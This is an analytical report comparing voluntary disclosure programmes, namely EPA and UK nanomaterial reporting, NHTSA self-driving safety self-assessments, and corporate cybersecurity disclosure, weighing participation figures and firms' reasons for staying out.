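Nanomaterials contain particles or structures smaller than about 100 nanometres (a ten-thousandth of a millimetre). At that size a familiar substance can have new properties, some of which may be harmful. In January 2008 the EPA launched the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program. In its basic part, companies would have six months to send in the information they already had. In its "in-depth" part, they would work with the agency on a plan for new tests.

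The EPA approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations. EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) gives the results:

- Sixteen companies and associations had sent information by the July deadline.
- The total had risen to 29 by 8 December 2008, covering 123 materials, and seven more companies had promised to send some.
- Four companies had agreed to take part in new testing.

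The EPA concluded that most companies "are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials".

Most of the basic submissions described a material's physical properties, its uses and how workers handled it, but very few included studies of its toxicity or of what happens to it in the environment.

The agency estimated that companies had not reported about 90 per cent of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale. It compared the submissions with a commercial catalogue of nanomaterials and an inventory of consumer products. It treated a substance as commercial if the catalogue listed at least five forms of it, or if at least one consumer product seemed to contain it. Companies had reported 28 of the 91 substances that met this test. The unreported share was higher for individual materials, because particles of the same substance in two sizes count as two materials.

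The 90 per cent figure is rough. The catalogue included foreign suppliers, and nobody had checked whether the consumer products contained nanomaterials. The cut-off of five forms was also a judgement. A different cut-off would change the percentage, but only a very different one would make the reporting look complete.

The EPA nonetheless called the programme successful at its midpoint, partly because the agency had learned things it would not otherwise have known within a year. Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) reached the opposite verdict on the same figures, and readers could find both verdicts on the day it appeared. The programme gave the EPA a useful sample of what companies were making, but not enough data to judge whether those materials were safe. The agency later cited these gaps when it proposed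 compulsory reporting (EPA, 2015).

Britain's scheme was older and smaller. Before it opened in September 2006, the environment department, Defra, sent a consultation paper to more than 120 interested parties and received 37 replies. *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2007) reported that the scheme had six submissions by April 2007, four of them from industry, and that Defra believed more were on the way. Thirteen months later the total was nine, according to *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2008). By December 2008 it was 11, nine from industry and two from universities. Companies' assurances that they were preparing a submission evidently did not reliably predict what they would send.

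### Enrolment and completion compared

The table gives the latest figures for each programme. Depending on the programme, "completed" means that a sponsor submitted final data, the EPA decided it had enough data, or a company or university sent in its information.

| Programme and date of figures | Eligible or approached | Enrolled | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Production Volume Challenge, July 2007 | 2,164 chemicals | 1,899 chemicals | 959 chemicals |
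| Children's programme, 2011 | 23 chemicals | 20 chemicals | 6 chemicals |
| US nanomaterials, existing data, December 2008 | More than 150 companies and 11 associations | 36 companies and associations | 29 companies and associations |
| US nanomaterials, new tests, December 2008 | The same | 4 companies | None; testing not yet designed |
| UK nanomaterials, December 2008 | Unknown | 11 submissions | 11 submissions |

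The rows are not directly comparable. A chemical can have dozens of makers but needs only one sponsor, so a programme that counts chemicals can look nearly complete even if many companies do nothing. The American nanomaterials figures count companies and associations instead, and the EPA may have approached some companies that made no nanomaterials.

Comparisons within each programme are more reliable, and they all show that firms supplied existing data more readily than they agreed to new tests. In the Challenge, companies submitted thousands of unpublished studies but proposed new tests for fewer than one data point in ten. In the children's programme, sponsors submitted first-tier data, most of it already existing, for 15 of 20 chemicals, but agreed to none of the seven requests for further tests. In the American nanomaterials programme, 29 companies and associations sent existing information,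 and four companies agreed to new testing.

Handing over an old study costs a company little and reveals nothing new to it, whereas a new test costs more and may produce an unfavourable result. The records can't show whether firms avoided new tests to save money or to avoid such a result, because each new test carried both the cost and the risk.

The British scheme showed that asking only for existing data does not guarantee a good response. The Challenge covered chemicals that companies had made for decades and had often studied, whereas many nanomaterials were still in research and development. A voluntary request for data probably works best where companies already hold many unpublished results, and so reveals least about the newest products.

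### Testing firms' reasons for staying out

These records rarely include companies' own explanations for refusing, and some explanations come second-hand from the EPA or from critics. The four common defences are that the tests would duplicate earlier work, that the data would expose trade secrets, that companies could not agree on how to share the cost, and that the programme's scope was unclear. Each defence can be compared with what companies did.

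The argument about duplication is partly right. According to Denison, the American Chemistry Council (formerly the Chemical Manufacturers Association) maintained that companies had always had the data to show that their chemicals were safe. The thousands of unpublished studies support the claim that much data existed, but sponsors used them to fill only about a third of the data points, and reviewers often found them inadequate.

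Avoiding duplicate tests explains even less about why companies stayed out of nanomaterial testing. Governments were already planning to test 14 nanomaterials, including carbon nanotubes, through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The four companies that agreed to new testing still covered only carbon nanotubes and a carbon nanoparticle. If companies had stayed out to avoid repeating the OECD's work, nanotube makers should have been the most reluctant to take part.

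Trade secrets are a more plausible worry for nanomaterials, where a particle's coating or shape may be a company's main asset. The EPA let companies mark information as confidential, and many did. EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* lists two participants who, in late 2008, were keeping even their names secret. Participation was low despite this protection, so concern about secrecy can't be the whole explanation, unless companies doubted that the EPA would keep its word. In the Challenge, sponsors knew that their data would go online, yet most eligible chemicals had sponsors.

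Testing costs are hard to share because one company's data on a chemical also serves every other company that makes it, which invites free riding. Consortia helped with this problem in the Challenge by dividing the bill and avoiding repeated tests, but the EPA reported that many sponsors had postponed their submissions because they had trouble coordinating with other members. The clearest evidence that cost mattered comes from the children's programme, where five submissions failed to arrive after the EPA stopped paying for expert panels.

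Unclear scope may have put off some companies in Britain. Bergeson (2008), in *DEFRA Posts Fifth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*, reported that Defra was rewriting its guidance to clarify the scheme's purpose and planned to publish it in February 2008. Only two more submissions arrived by December. The scope of the children's programme was much clearer, because the EPA had named the chemicals and published a list of tests, but sponsors still refused every request for further tests.

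Liability is a fifth possible reason, and the American nanomaterials programme shows why a company might worry about it. The EPA found 18 materials in the submissions that might count as new chemicals, which companies must generally report to the agency before making them commercially. Technology Law Source (2009) pointed out that several participants had reason to be relieved that the EPA's report did not state an official position. The agency also acknowledged that the programme had helped it identify companies that needed to file notices. A company that had overlooked the rule was therefore more likely to be caught if it volunteered. It is not known whether this kept any company away, but a regulator could reduce the risk by giving volunteers a fixed period to correct such mistakes without penalty.

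## Public registers and crash histories of self-driving vehicle developers

The EPA asked chemical companies for data, but NHTSA's 2017 guidance asks developers of self-driving vehicles only to describe, in a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment, how they handle twelve topics. The hours in the table come from the *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that NHTSA filed to renew the programme in 2025.

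| Topic | What the developer describes | Estimated hours |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | How it looks for hazards and designs against them | 30 |
| Operating conditions | The places, roads, speeds and weather the system can handle | 25 |
| Detection and response | How the car reacts to traffic, pedestrians and emergency vehicles | 45 |
| Fallback | What the car does when something fails | 90 |
| Validation | How the developer tests the system | 90 |
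| Human-machine interface | How the car communicates with people inside and outside it | 25 |
| Cybersecurity | How it keeps attackers out | 25 |
| Crashworthiness | How the car protects its occupants | 25 |
| After a crash | How the car returns to a safe state | 25 |
| Data recording | What it stores so that investigators can reconstruct a crash | 90 |
| Education | How it trains staff and informs customers | 45 |
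| Laws | How the car obeys traffic rules | 85 |

NHTSA puts the labour cost at about $70,600 per document. It expects its own staff to spend about four hours a year reading new documents and posting links, at a cost to the government of $256. On validation, the topic closest to safety testing, the agency suggests simulation, track tests and road tests, and mentions that an outside body could run them, but it requires no particular test and sets no pass mark.

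### How many developers published

Consumer Watchdog's *Companies’ Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments* reported that a few months after the guidance appeared, only Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, had published a self-assessment. General Motors and Ford had followed by September 2018, when *Few Carmakers Submit Self-Driving Car Safety Reports* (Laing, 2018) reported that 55 companies held permits to test self-driving cars in California. Slides on the website of NIST, the federal standards institute, list 16 such documents by June 2019. In April 2021 the carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2021), put the number of developers that had published one at "nearly 30".

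The total has hardly changed since, though there has been a lot of turnover. NHTSA counted 27 in October 2024, and the August 2026 copy of its index has 26 companies with working links. Of the 16 documents from June 2019, ten still had working links in August 2026 and five belonged to companies whose links NHTSA had removed. The other, a joint document by Mercedes-Benz and Bosch, was missing from both the working and the removed links. BMW is missing from both too, although Eno Center for Transportation's *New Automated Vehicle Safety Self-Assessment from BMW Reveals AV Technology Progress* called its document one of the most thorough to date. A company's absence from the index therefore doesn't prove that it never published.

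NHTSA's yearly figures show one self-assessment for 2018 and one for 2019, which cannot be right if 16 were available by June 2019. The agency had planned for 20 new self-assessments a year and now expects four.

Fear of legislation does not obviously explain the early rise in participation. When Laing counted three participants, bills pending in both houses of Congress would have made safety evaluations compulsory. Neither bill became law, yet NHTSA's *U.S. Department of Transportation Recognizes Companies for Publicly Releasing AV Safety Self-Assessments* names six companies that joined from late 2018 onwards. Some of them may have started writing their self-assessments while the bills were still pending.

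The 55 permit holders are a poor denominator for the participation rate, which would be 5 per cent with three participants. California requires the permit for testing on its roads, so the list includes companies that were years from carrying passengers and leaves out those that tested only in other states. Volkswagen held a permit but said it was concentrating its testing in Germany. A carmaker may also leave the self-assessment to a joint venture with a different name.

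NHTSA later built a better list by combining the companies on its index, California's permit holders and the companies that had reported crashes, then removing those no longer operating in the United States. Of the 59 developers left, 27, or 46 per cent, had published. Excluding four dead links and two links to ordinary web pages lowers the share to 36 per cent. Even that figure probably overstates participation, because companies that published were listed automatically, while those that did not were counted only if they held a California permit or had reported a crash.

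Participants probably account for most of the driverless miles on American roads, although counting companies instead of miles gives a very different answer. Waymo, the first to publish, was some 200 million driverless miles ahead of Tesla, according to TechRadar's September 2026 article *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*.

Laing also asked five carmakers that had not published about their plans. Volkswagen said it would publish when it began testing and deploying in the United States. Honda had no plans to publish in the near future, Hyundai would not publish for the moment, Toyota would "continue to explore" the idea, and Fiat Chrysler made no commitment. Eight years later, Volkswagen was on the index. The other four were not listed under their own names, though Hyundai controls Motional, which is listed. Volkswagen's explanation has held up best, perhaps because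 the company stated the condition under which it would publish.

### Brochures or evidence

The first three documents were 33 to 44 pages long. Traffic Technology Today noted that all three companies were testing cars that could drive themselves within a mapped area of a city. Ford described how it trained the two-person teams in its test cars. General Motors said it would keep people in its cars until the cars could drive safely without them. Waymo described its tests on public roads, on a closed course and in simulation.

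John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog, a Californian campaign group, told Laing that these documents were more like "slick marketing brochures" than evidence of which tests the cars had passed. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation told NHTSA in 2021 that the voluntary approach had proved "highly effective". It cited the number of developers that had published them, which does not show whether the documents were informative.

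The two sides judged the programme by different aims. NHTSA says it encourages publication to support public trust, which a good brochure may do. Simpson wanted proof of safety, which NHTSA never asked for under the programme. The documents have had at least one practical use, since NHTSA says some states read them before issuing a testing permit.

Later self-assessments have generally contained more information, according to the Eno Center, a transport think tank. But as of October 2024, NHTSA knew of no developer that had updated its full self-assessment, although two had added appendices. A self-assessment from 2018 may therefore describe software that the company replaced long ago.

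Written assurances also do not always match what happens on the road. To import a driverless shuttle, the company running it in Las Vegas declared to the government that its attendants would be able to take control if necessary. After the shuttle had a minor crash on its first day, the National Transportation Safety Board found that the attendant could not easily reach the manual controller, as it described in a letter to NHTSA (NTSB, 2021). There is little reason to trust a voluntary document more than a declaration made to the government.

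A developer's self-assessment can also cover a topic that its vehicles handle badly. Self-assessments are supposed to address emergency vehicles, but Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reports that NHTSA wrote to developers in July 2026 about a trend of self-driving vehicles failing to yield to first responders.

### Two attempts to get more information

In June 2020 NHTSA launched AV TEST, an online map of where companies were testing self-driving vehicles. Participants chose how much to disclose about the number of vehicles, the streets they used, the dates of testing and the training of safety drivers. The programme began with nine companies and eight states. By January 2021 it had 52 participants, 26 of them companies, according to Transport Topics' *DOT Expands AV TEST Program*. In June 2023 it had 19 states and 38 other participants, according to FreightWaves' *NHTSA rejects call to make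 AV test reporting mandatory*.

The information developers submitted was poorer than these numbers suggest. The NTSB complained in 2021 that developers largely ignored the reporting guidelines and that their reports contained little of technical or safety relevance. NHTSA acknowledged in its 2023 *Supporting Statement* that entries could become outdated, because a company might never report that a test had ended. The agency also had fewer participants than it had estimated.

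An association of truck drivers asked NHTSA to make reporting compulsory. The agency replied that compulsory reporting and the collection of safety information were both outside the project's scope. But FreightWaves pointed out that, at the launch, NHTSA had promised "other safety-related information" as well as testing locations. The agency had in effect narrowed the project to what companies were willing to supply.

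AV TEST's status in late 2026 is unclear. A federal agency needs White House approval to collect information from the public, and the listing for the *Automated Vehicle Transparency & Engagement for Safe Testing (AV TEST) Initiative* gives 30 June 2026 as the date that approval expires.

The second attempt, NHTSA's *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), known as AV STEP, proposed a far more demanding voluntary programme. An applicant would have submitted a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its vehicle was acceptably safe for a particular use. An independent specialist would have assessed the case before NHTSA decided whether to admit the applicant and on what terms. Participants would then have reported regularly and after certain events, and NHTSA would have published much of what it received.

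In return, AV STEP offered a new route to exemptions from federal vehicle standards, which a company may need if, for instance, its car has no brake pedal. But a self-driving car that meets the existing standards needs no federal approval, so its developer would have gained little from joining except a chance to show that it took safety seriously.

NHTSA withdrew the proposal in late June 2026, before the programme had begun. According to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the agency expected "sparse participation". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation had warned that the burden of reporting would probably outweigh the benefits for most potential applicants. Others had doubts about the independent assessors, or disagreed about how the programme should fit with state rules. The non-profit National Safety Council wanted the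 programme to be compulsory.

The forecast of low participation is plausible, but it relied on comments from companies that could hope to get easier terms by threatening to stay away. In 2021 the Alliance had proposed a pilot programme in which developers would share data in return for another route onto the road, so it did not object to the exchange in principle. In the economic models, a benefit sustains a voluntary regime only if firms that opt out can't get it elsewhere. NHTSA weakened its own offer in the spring and summer of 2025 by expanding one exemption programme and simplifying another, which let companies seek the main reward without submitting to AV STEP's independent assessment.

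Politics may have mattered as much as participation, because NHTSA published the proposal five days before a change of president, and the new administration preferred to remove what it saw as barriers to deployment. Of the three programmes, only the self-assessment, which requires the least of developers, has a current approval on record, valid until April 2028.

### Uber's move to Arizona

In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without the testing permit that California law required. It argued that the cars were not autonomous under state law because a person had to watch the road at all times. The state disagreed and revoked the cars' registrations. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, which required no such permit and whose governor publicly welcomed the company.

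The permit was compulsory, so Uber was arguing that a law did not cover its product, rather than opting out of a voluntary scheme. Tesla later made much the same argument about its own software.

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and the operator behind the wheel was not paying attention. The NTSB found that Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. This broke no federal rule, because none required such a system. The NTSB also criticised how Uber managed risk, and faulted Arizona for having no process to review a test's safety before approving it.

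The order of events does not by itself show that Herzberg died because Uber had avoided California's permit. Uber obtained a California permit in March 2017, a year before the crash, and went on testing in Arizona as well. The permit at that time mainly required insurance, trained test drivers, and reports on crashes and on the occasions when a driver had to take over. The state did not test the software, so Uber could perhaps have run the same car with the same inattentive operator in San Francisco.

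Uber's failure to publish a self-assessment before the crash probably made even less difference. NHTSA's guidance encouraged developers to consider monitoring whether the person behind the wheel was attentive, but nobody would have checked what Uber wrote about this. After the crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA make self-assessments compulsory and evaluate them, including whether a developer had adequate safeguards against inattentive operators, but NHTSA has done neither.

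The lack of any outside review is a more convincing contributing cause. A reviewer could have asked about emergency braking and the supervision of operators, two of the things that went wrong. Nobody can know whether Uber would have answered candidly, or whether Arizona would have acted on the answer. The braking problem, at least, was fixable, since Uber worked with Volvo after the crash to keep the car's own braking system running alongside the self-driving software.

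Uber published a self-assessment only after the crash. Laing's September 2018 count of three companies did not include Uber, but NIST's June 2019 list does. Uber later sold its self-driving business to Aurora, another developer, so its dead link on the index does not mean that it refused a second time.

### Tesla's label and its driverless cars

Tesla also had a California permit in 2018, according to Laing, but it is not on NHTSA's index. The software in its customers' cars is labeled Level 2, which is enough to explain why that software is not covered.

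That explanation does not cover Tesla's newer taxi service. Bonk (2026) reported in August, in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, that the cars in Austin appeared to be operating fully autonomously. On 3 September, Tesla announced that its fleet had driven more than a million miles without a safety monitor in the car, up from 380,000 in late July, according to James (2026) in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. NHTSA defines a self-driving system as one that drives without any expectation of an attentive human driver, which fits the taxis but not the cars Tesla sells with driver assistance.

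The main obstacle to Tesla's joining therefore no longer applies to at least part of its fleet, but the August 2026 index still doesn't include the company. This suggests the Level 2 label was not its only reason for staying out. Tesla may see no benefit in publishing, or may not have done so yet because driverless operation on this scale is recent.

The label's benefit to Tesla is clearer in California, where it let the company avoid legal reporting duties, than at the federal level. Staying off the federal index saved Tesla only the work of writing a document, because a company can put driverless cars on the road without one. Tesla's taxi service grew after years of non-participation, but there is no good reason to think non-participation caused the growth, since Waymo published first and is much further ahead.

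The same caution applies to crashes. Between May 2016 and March 2019 the NTSB investigated four crashes in which a Tesla was operating in partial automation, three of them fatal. It found that in all four the driver was distracted and not properly supervising the system. The first happened more than a year before the self-assessment programme existed, on a road for which Tesla had not designed the system. The NTSB asked NHTSA to verify that carmakers restrict such systems to suitable conditions, and NHTSA replied that it had no plans to develop a method for doing so. Publishing a self-assessment would not have restricted where the system could be used. If Tesla's label contributed to these crashes, it did so by leaving drivers to watch the road, a task the NTSB observed that people generally do badly.

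Crash records seem to offer a more direct test of whether staying out makes a company less safe, provided the comparison between participants and holdouts accounts for how far and where their vehicles drive. Developers must report certain crashes to NHTSA, but *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that raw counts reflect these differences as well as the system's behaviour. If Tesla and Waymo each had one reportable crash per 100,000 miles, Tesla's first million driverless miles would produce 10 crashes, while 200 million Waymo miles would produce 2,000.

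Deaths are even less informative at this stage. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven. A system with ten times that death rate would still have about a nine in ten chance of driving a million miles without a death.

A fair comparison would need each company's mileage, broken down by type of road and by whether anyone was supervising the car. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, asked NHTSA to have developers state in their self-assessments how and where they would publish crash and mileage data. NHTSA replied that this would require revising the 2017 guidance, and that no revision was under way.

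## Surveys and filings on which firms disclose cybersecurity weaknesses

Outsiders can discover more about a company's cybersecurity than about the safety of self-driving cars, whose developers hold most of the safety data. A researcher can check whether a company's website invites reports of flaws, and hackers or customers sometimes reveal an attack that the company had kept secret.

Companies have three kinds of cybersecurity information to disclose, and different people pay when they keep it to themselves:

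- **Flaws in their products.** Buyers go on using a device that criminals can break into. Strangers may suffer too, because criminals can use hijacked devices to attack other people.
- **Attacks they have suffered.** Customers don't know that they should cancel a stolen card, and investors pay too much for the company's shares until the news comes out.
- **Threat information,** such as the internet address an attack came from. Other companies lose a chance to block the same attacker. The silent company loses nothing and can still use other companies' warnings, so it can easily free ride.

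### Makers of connected devices

Since 2018 the security consultancy Copper Horse has checked which makers of connected consumer devices, such as smart televisions and fitness trackers, publish a vulnerability disclosure policy. The policy tells security researchers how to report a flaw. Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT*, a report for the IoT Security Foundation, give the results for each year:

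| 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7% | 13.3% | 18.9% | 21.6% | 27.1% | 24.0% | 35.6% | 40.5% |

The share of makers with a policy fell in 2023 because Copper Horse added many more makers to the survey. It rose most in 2024, when a British law began to require such policies, and some of the new policies mention that law. The 2023 figure is therefore a better guide to what voluntary advice had achieved. That year, after five years of surveys, about three in four makers still had no policy.

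European makers had always lagged before 2024, but by 2025 they were slightly ahead, with 47 per cent publishing a policy, up from 40 per cent a year earlier. The share in North America rose from 38 to 45 per cent, while in Asia it hardly changed, at just under 35 per cent. South America and Oceania had only 11 makers between them, two of which had a policy.

Part of the latest rise came from changes in the sample. Copper Horse finds makers through retailers' best-seller lists, so the sample changes every year. In 2025 it added 68 makers, of which only 16 had a policy, and dropped 35 that had stopped selling connected devices or whose websites had disappeared. Among makers that stayed in the survey, 24 gained a policy and five lost one. These numbers imply that almost none of the 35 dropped makers had a policy, so dropping them would alone have raised the share from 35.6 to about 38 per cent.

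Having a policy doesn't mean that a maker deals with the reports it receives. Only 136 of the 199 makers with a policy in 2025 gave any indication of how long they would take to respond. Six had policies that ruled out making a flaw public. HackerOne, which handles such reports for manufacturers, publishes how often its clients respond within its recommended times. Panesar and colleagues found that the exercise company Peloton did so for 11 per cent of reports and the barbecue maker Weber for 33 per cent, though some flaws take much longer to investigate than others. The kitchenware brand Tefal printed the address of its policy in product manuals, but by 2025 the link no longer worked.

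A different survey, Consumer Reports' *More Smart Home Companies Want to Hear from Security Researchers* (2025), had much more favourable results. Only 10 of 75 smart-home device makers had no dedicated security contact, down from 21 a year earlier. The test was easier, since companies needed only a contact address rather than a policy, and the survey followed the same 75 companies instead of adding obscure newcomers. Such surveys can also easily miss things. Consumer Reports had to correct its article after one company, Abode, pointed out that it did have a contact.

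### The Secure by Design pledge

In May 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, a different body from the AI testing centre CAISI) asked software companies to sign a pledge with seven goals. Lists by ExecutiveGov and CyberMaterial together cover all seven:

1. Get more customers to use multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password to log in.
2. Reduce the use of default passwords.
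3. Eliminate or reduce whole classes of flaw, instead of fixing them one at a time.
4. Get more customers to install security updates.
5. Publish a vulnerability disclosure policy that allows the public to test the company's products.
6. Be more open about flaws in those products.
7. Make it easier for customers to gather evidence of a break-in.

CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* states that the pledge is voluntary and not legally binding. Sixty-eight companies signed it at launch. CISA's undated *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* lists 267, and Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026) put the total at 367 in June 2026. The Bright Defense figure is less certain than CISA's because it comes from a security company's own blog. Nobody has a good count of how many software companies could have signed, so the participation rate cannot be calculated.

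Amazon Web Services and Cisco are on the list of 267, but Adobe, Apple, Atlassian and Broadcom are not, at least under those names. Those four may have signed since, and a company can pursue all seven goals without signing, so their absence is weak evidence about the security of their products.

There is little independent evidence that signers have kept the pledge. Each company promised to show the public measurable progress within a year of signing, but it measures that progress from its own starting point. A company that raised its customers' use of multi-factor authentication from 5 to 6 per cent could therefore report progress. CISA links to companies' reports on its website but says it does not endorse the companies or their products. Jack Cable, who worked on the pledge at CISA, told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that some companies had begun to publish reports. The agency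 had also decided not to remove signers that fell behind.

The pledge was still voluntary in mid-2026. Bright Defense recommended that software buyers use the list of signers as a starting point for questioning their suppliers. A buyer would learn more by asking for the supplier's progress report, because a company can be on the list without ever having published one.

### Attacks that listed companies kept quiet

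In 2011 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, issued guidance on when listed companies should disclose cyberattacks. Companies had to disclose an attack that materially damaged the business, but their managers judged what counted as material, which gave them a lot of discretion in practice.

Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, examined 276 attacks on 156 listed companies between 2010 and 2015. They combined two databases of attacks and checked the dates against news reports and company filings. Companies often eventually disclose when they first learned of an attack, so the researchers could distinguish attacks that a company hid from those it had not noticed. They counted an attack as withheld if an outsider discovered it after the company had known about it for at least two days without disclosing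 it. The retailer Target, for example, confirmed the theft of data on 40 million payment cards three weeks after the breach, when others had already discovered it.

The table gives averages for each group. The price changes are relative to the stock market as a whole.

| | Disclosed by the company | Withheld, then found by outsiders | Found by outsiders, but immaterial according to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
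| Number of attacks | 143 | 47 | 86 |
| Severity, from 0 to 10 | 4.32 | 4.92 | 3.08 |
| Change in share price after 3 trading days | −0.33% | −1.47% | +0.27% |
| Change after 30 trading days | −0.72% | −3.56% | +0.95% |
| Company's market value | $48 billion | $27 billion | $85 billion |

The price falls were statistically significant only for withheld attacks. The companies' own estimates of the damage were also higher for withheld attacks, at 1.8 per cent of market value compared with 0.6 per cent for disclosed ones. However, these estimates were available for only 13 withheld and 19 disclosed attacks, and the difference was not statistically significant. Amir and colleagues conclude that companies disclose their milder attacks and hide the more severe ones.

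This conclusion depends heavily on how the researchers grouped the attacks. If an outsider found an attack and the company called it immaterial, they put it in the third group, which removed most of the minor cases from the withheld group. In 30 of those 86 cases the company had ignored the reports, and the researchers treated its silence as a claim that the attack was immaterial. If the second and third groups are combined, the attacks that outsiders found have an average severity of 3.7, lower than for disclosed attacks. The average price fall after 30 trading days is 0.6 per cent, about the same as for disclosed attacks.

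Separating the groups makes sense because companies had no duty to disclose immaterial attacks, but a fair comparison would also remove immaterial attacks from the disclosed group. The study shows that companies hid some serious attacks and that their shares fell when the news came out. It is less clear that hidden attacks are generally worse than disclosed ones. Large attacks may also be easier for outsiders to discover, and attacks that nobody discovered are missing from the data.

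Amir and colleagues also estimate how suspicious investors must be before managers disclose an attack. Following Dye's model, they assume that investors mark down a silent company's shares by the chance that it is hiding an attack, multiplied by the average damage of a hidden attack. A manager does better by disclosing any attack that would cost less than this markdown. The estimate has three steps:

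1. Disclosed attacks cost 0.72 per cent of share value on average. If disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the largest loss that managers will admit to, that largest loss is twice the average, or 1.44 per cent.
2. Withheld attacks cost 3.56 per cent on average.
3. Dividing 1.44 by 3.56 gives 0.40, so managers disclose when investors already see about a 40 per cent chance that the company is hiding an attack.

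This figure is very rough. It could be as low as 20 per cent without the assumption that losses are evenly spread. Using companies' own damage estimates instead of share prices raises it to 69 per cent.

It is also unclear whether investors punish the concealment itself. Among the 38 companies that published a damage estimate, withholding an attack was associated with an extra share-price fall of about 2.3 per cent over three days, after accounting for the damage. Amir and colleagues found no penalty when they tried to correct for self-selection, using differences in state disclosure laws as an instrument. But these laws only weakly predicted which companies withheld an attack, and the resulting estimates, a gain of 20 percentage points over three days and a loss of 12 over 30 days, are too erratic to rely on.

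Managers can benefit at other investors' expense when their company does not disclose a cyberattack. In a later study, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading in cases where companies withheld news of an attack. Managers were less likely to trade on the information before disclosing it when state law clearly required them to report the attack.

### Members that receive warnings but send none

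CISA runs Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that the US government launched in March 2016 for members to exchange technical warnings about cyberattacks. The first row of the table, from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), includes state governments, foreign partners and industry groups as well as companies, so the number of companies is smaller than the row shows.

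| Members | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the federal government | 74 | 155 | 219 | 223 | 252 | 129 | 117 | 71 | 87 |
| Federal agencies | 30 | 33 | 33 | 45 | 52 | 21 | 18 | 17 | 18 |

Most members in the early years only received information. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), only 2 of 188 members sent CISA any warnings in 2017, and 9 of 252 did in 2018. Both shares are far below the roughly 20 per cent of participants that reported their results to WasteWise, the EPA's waste-reduction programme.

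Some of these members may have wanted to share but found it difficult. Several told the auditors about incompatible file formats or asked for training in how to send information. CISA had no dedicated staff for the service in 2017 and 2018, and its manager was spending only a fifth of her time on it by 2018. Of 17 members that gave the auditors their views, 11 said the warnings lacked the background needed to decide what to do. A service with few contributors has little to offer new members, so they have less reason to join or contribute.

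The number of warnings has depended on one or two large contributors. It fell from 9.9 million in 2021 to 0.8 million in 2022, after a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million stopped taking part. It then rose from about 1 million in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024, mainly because a cybersecurity company joined that March. Without that company, the 2024 total would have been little more than 2 million. The company's platform collects data from its customers, so it could share warnings in bulk with little extra effort.

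The fall in membership does not prove that companies share less overall. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) describes many other channels, including FBI briefings, a Defense Department portal for its contractors and a Treasury service for banks that began in May 2024. The audits are also a poor guide to why members left. In the latest one, the auditors asked 135 members for their views and only 10 replied, all private organisations that were still members. Those interviewed found the service useful, but dissatisfied members had probably already left.

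A 2015 law reduces the legal risks for companies that share information about cyber threats. It shields them from liability if they follow its procedures, and *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* lists an antitrust exemption and protection for lawyer-client confidentiality among the law's provisions. The law expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. The current extension runs until 11 December 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want the law to last until 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, the chair of the responsible committee, will not accept a long renewal without a provision on free speech.

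### Size, customers and lawsuits

Large and popular companies seem to be more open about flaws in their products. Copper Horse looked at the makers of up to 15 popular connected devices at each of several big retailers, and found that 86 per cent of those in Britain had a disclosure policy, as did 78 per cent in the United States and 77 per cent in Europe. The figure for all makers in its survey was 40.5 per cent. Copper Horse could not measure sales, so popularity is only a rough guide to size. It also found a vehicle tracker on Walmart's website with no brand name, so a researcher who discovered a flaw would have had nobody to report it to.

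The evidence on size is weaker for attacks. In Amir and colleagues' study, companies that disclosed an attack were larger than those that withheld one, and more financial analysts followed them (14 on average, compared with 10). But neither size nor the number of analysts was statistically significant when the researchers analyzed all the companies' characteristics together. The largest companies were those that called their attacks immaterial. A $50 million loss is serious for a company worth $1 billion but minor for one worth $85 billion, so large companies more often have a valid reason not to disclose an attack.

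Poor internal controls were a better predictor of nondisclosure. Companies that withheld news of an attack had reported an average of 0.66 serious weaknesses in their financial controls over the previous five years, compared with 0.08 for companies that disclosed. Their managers may have been dishonest, or disorganised and slow to get the facts to the people who write the company's announcements.

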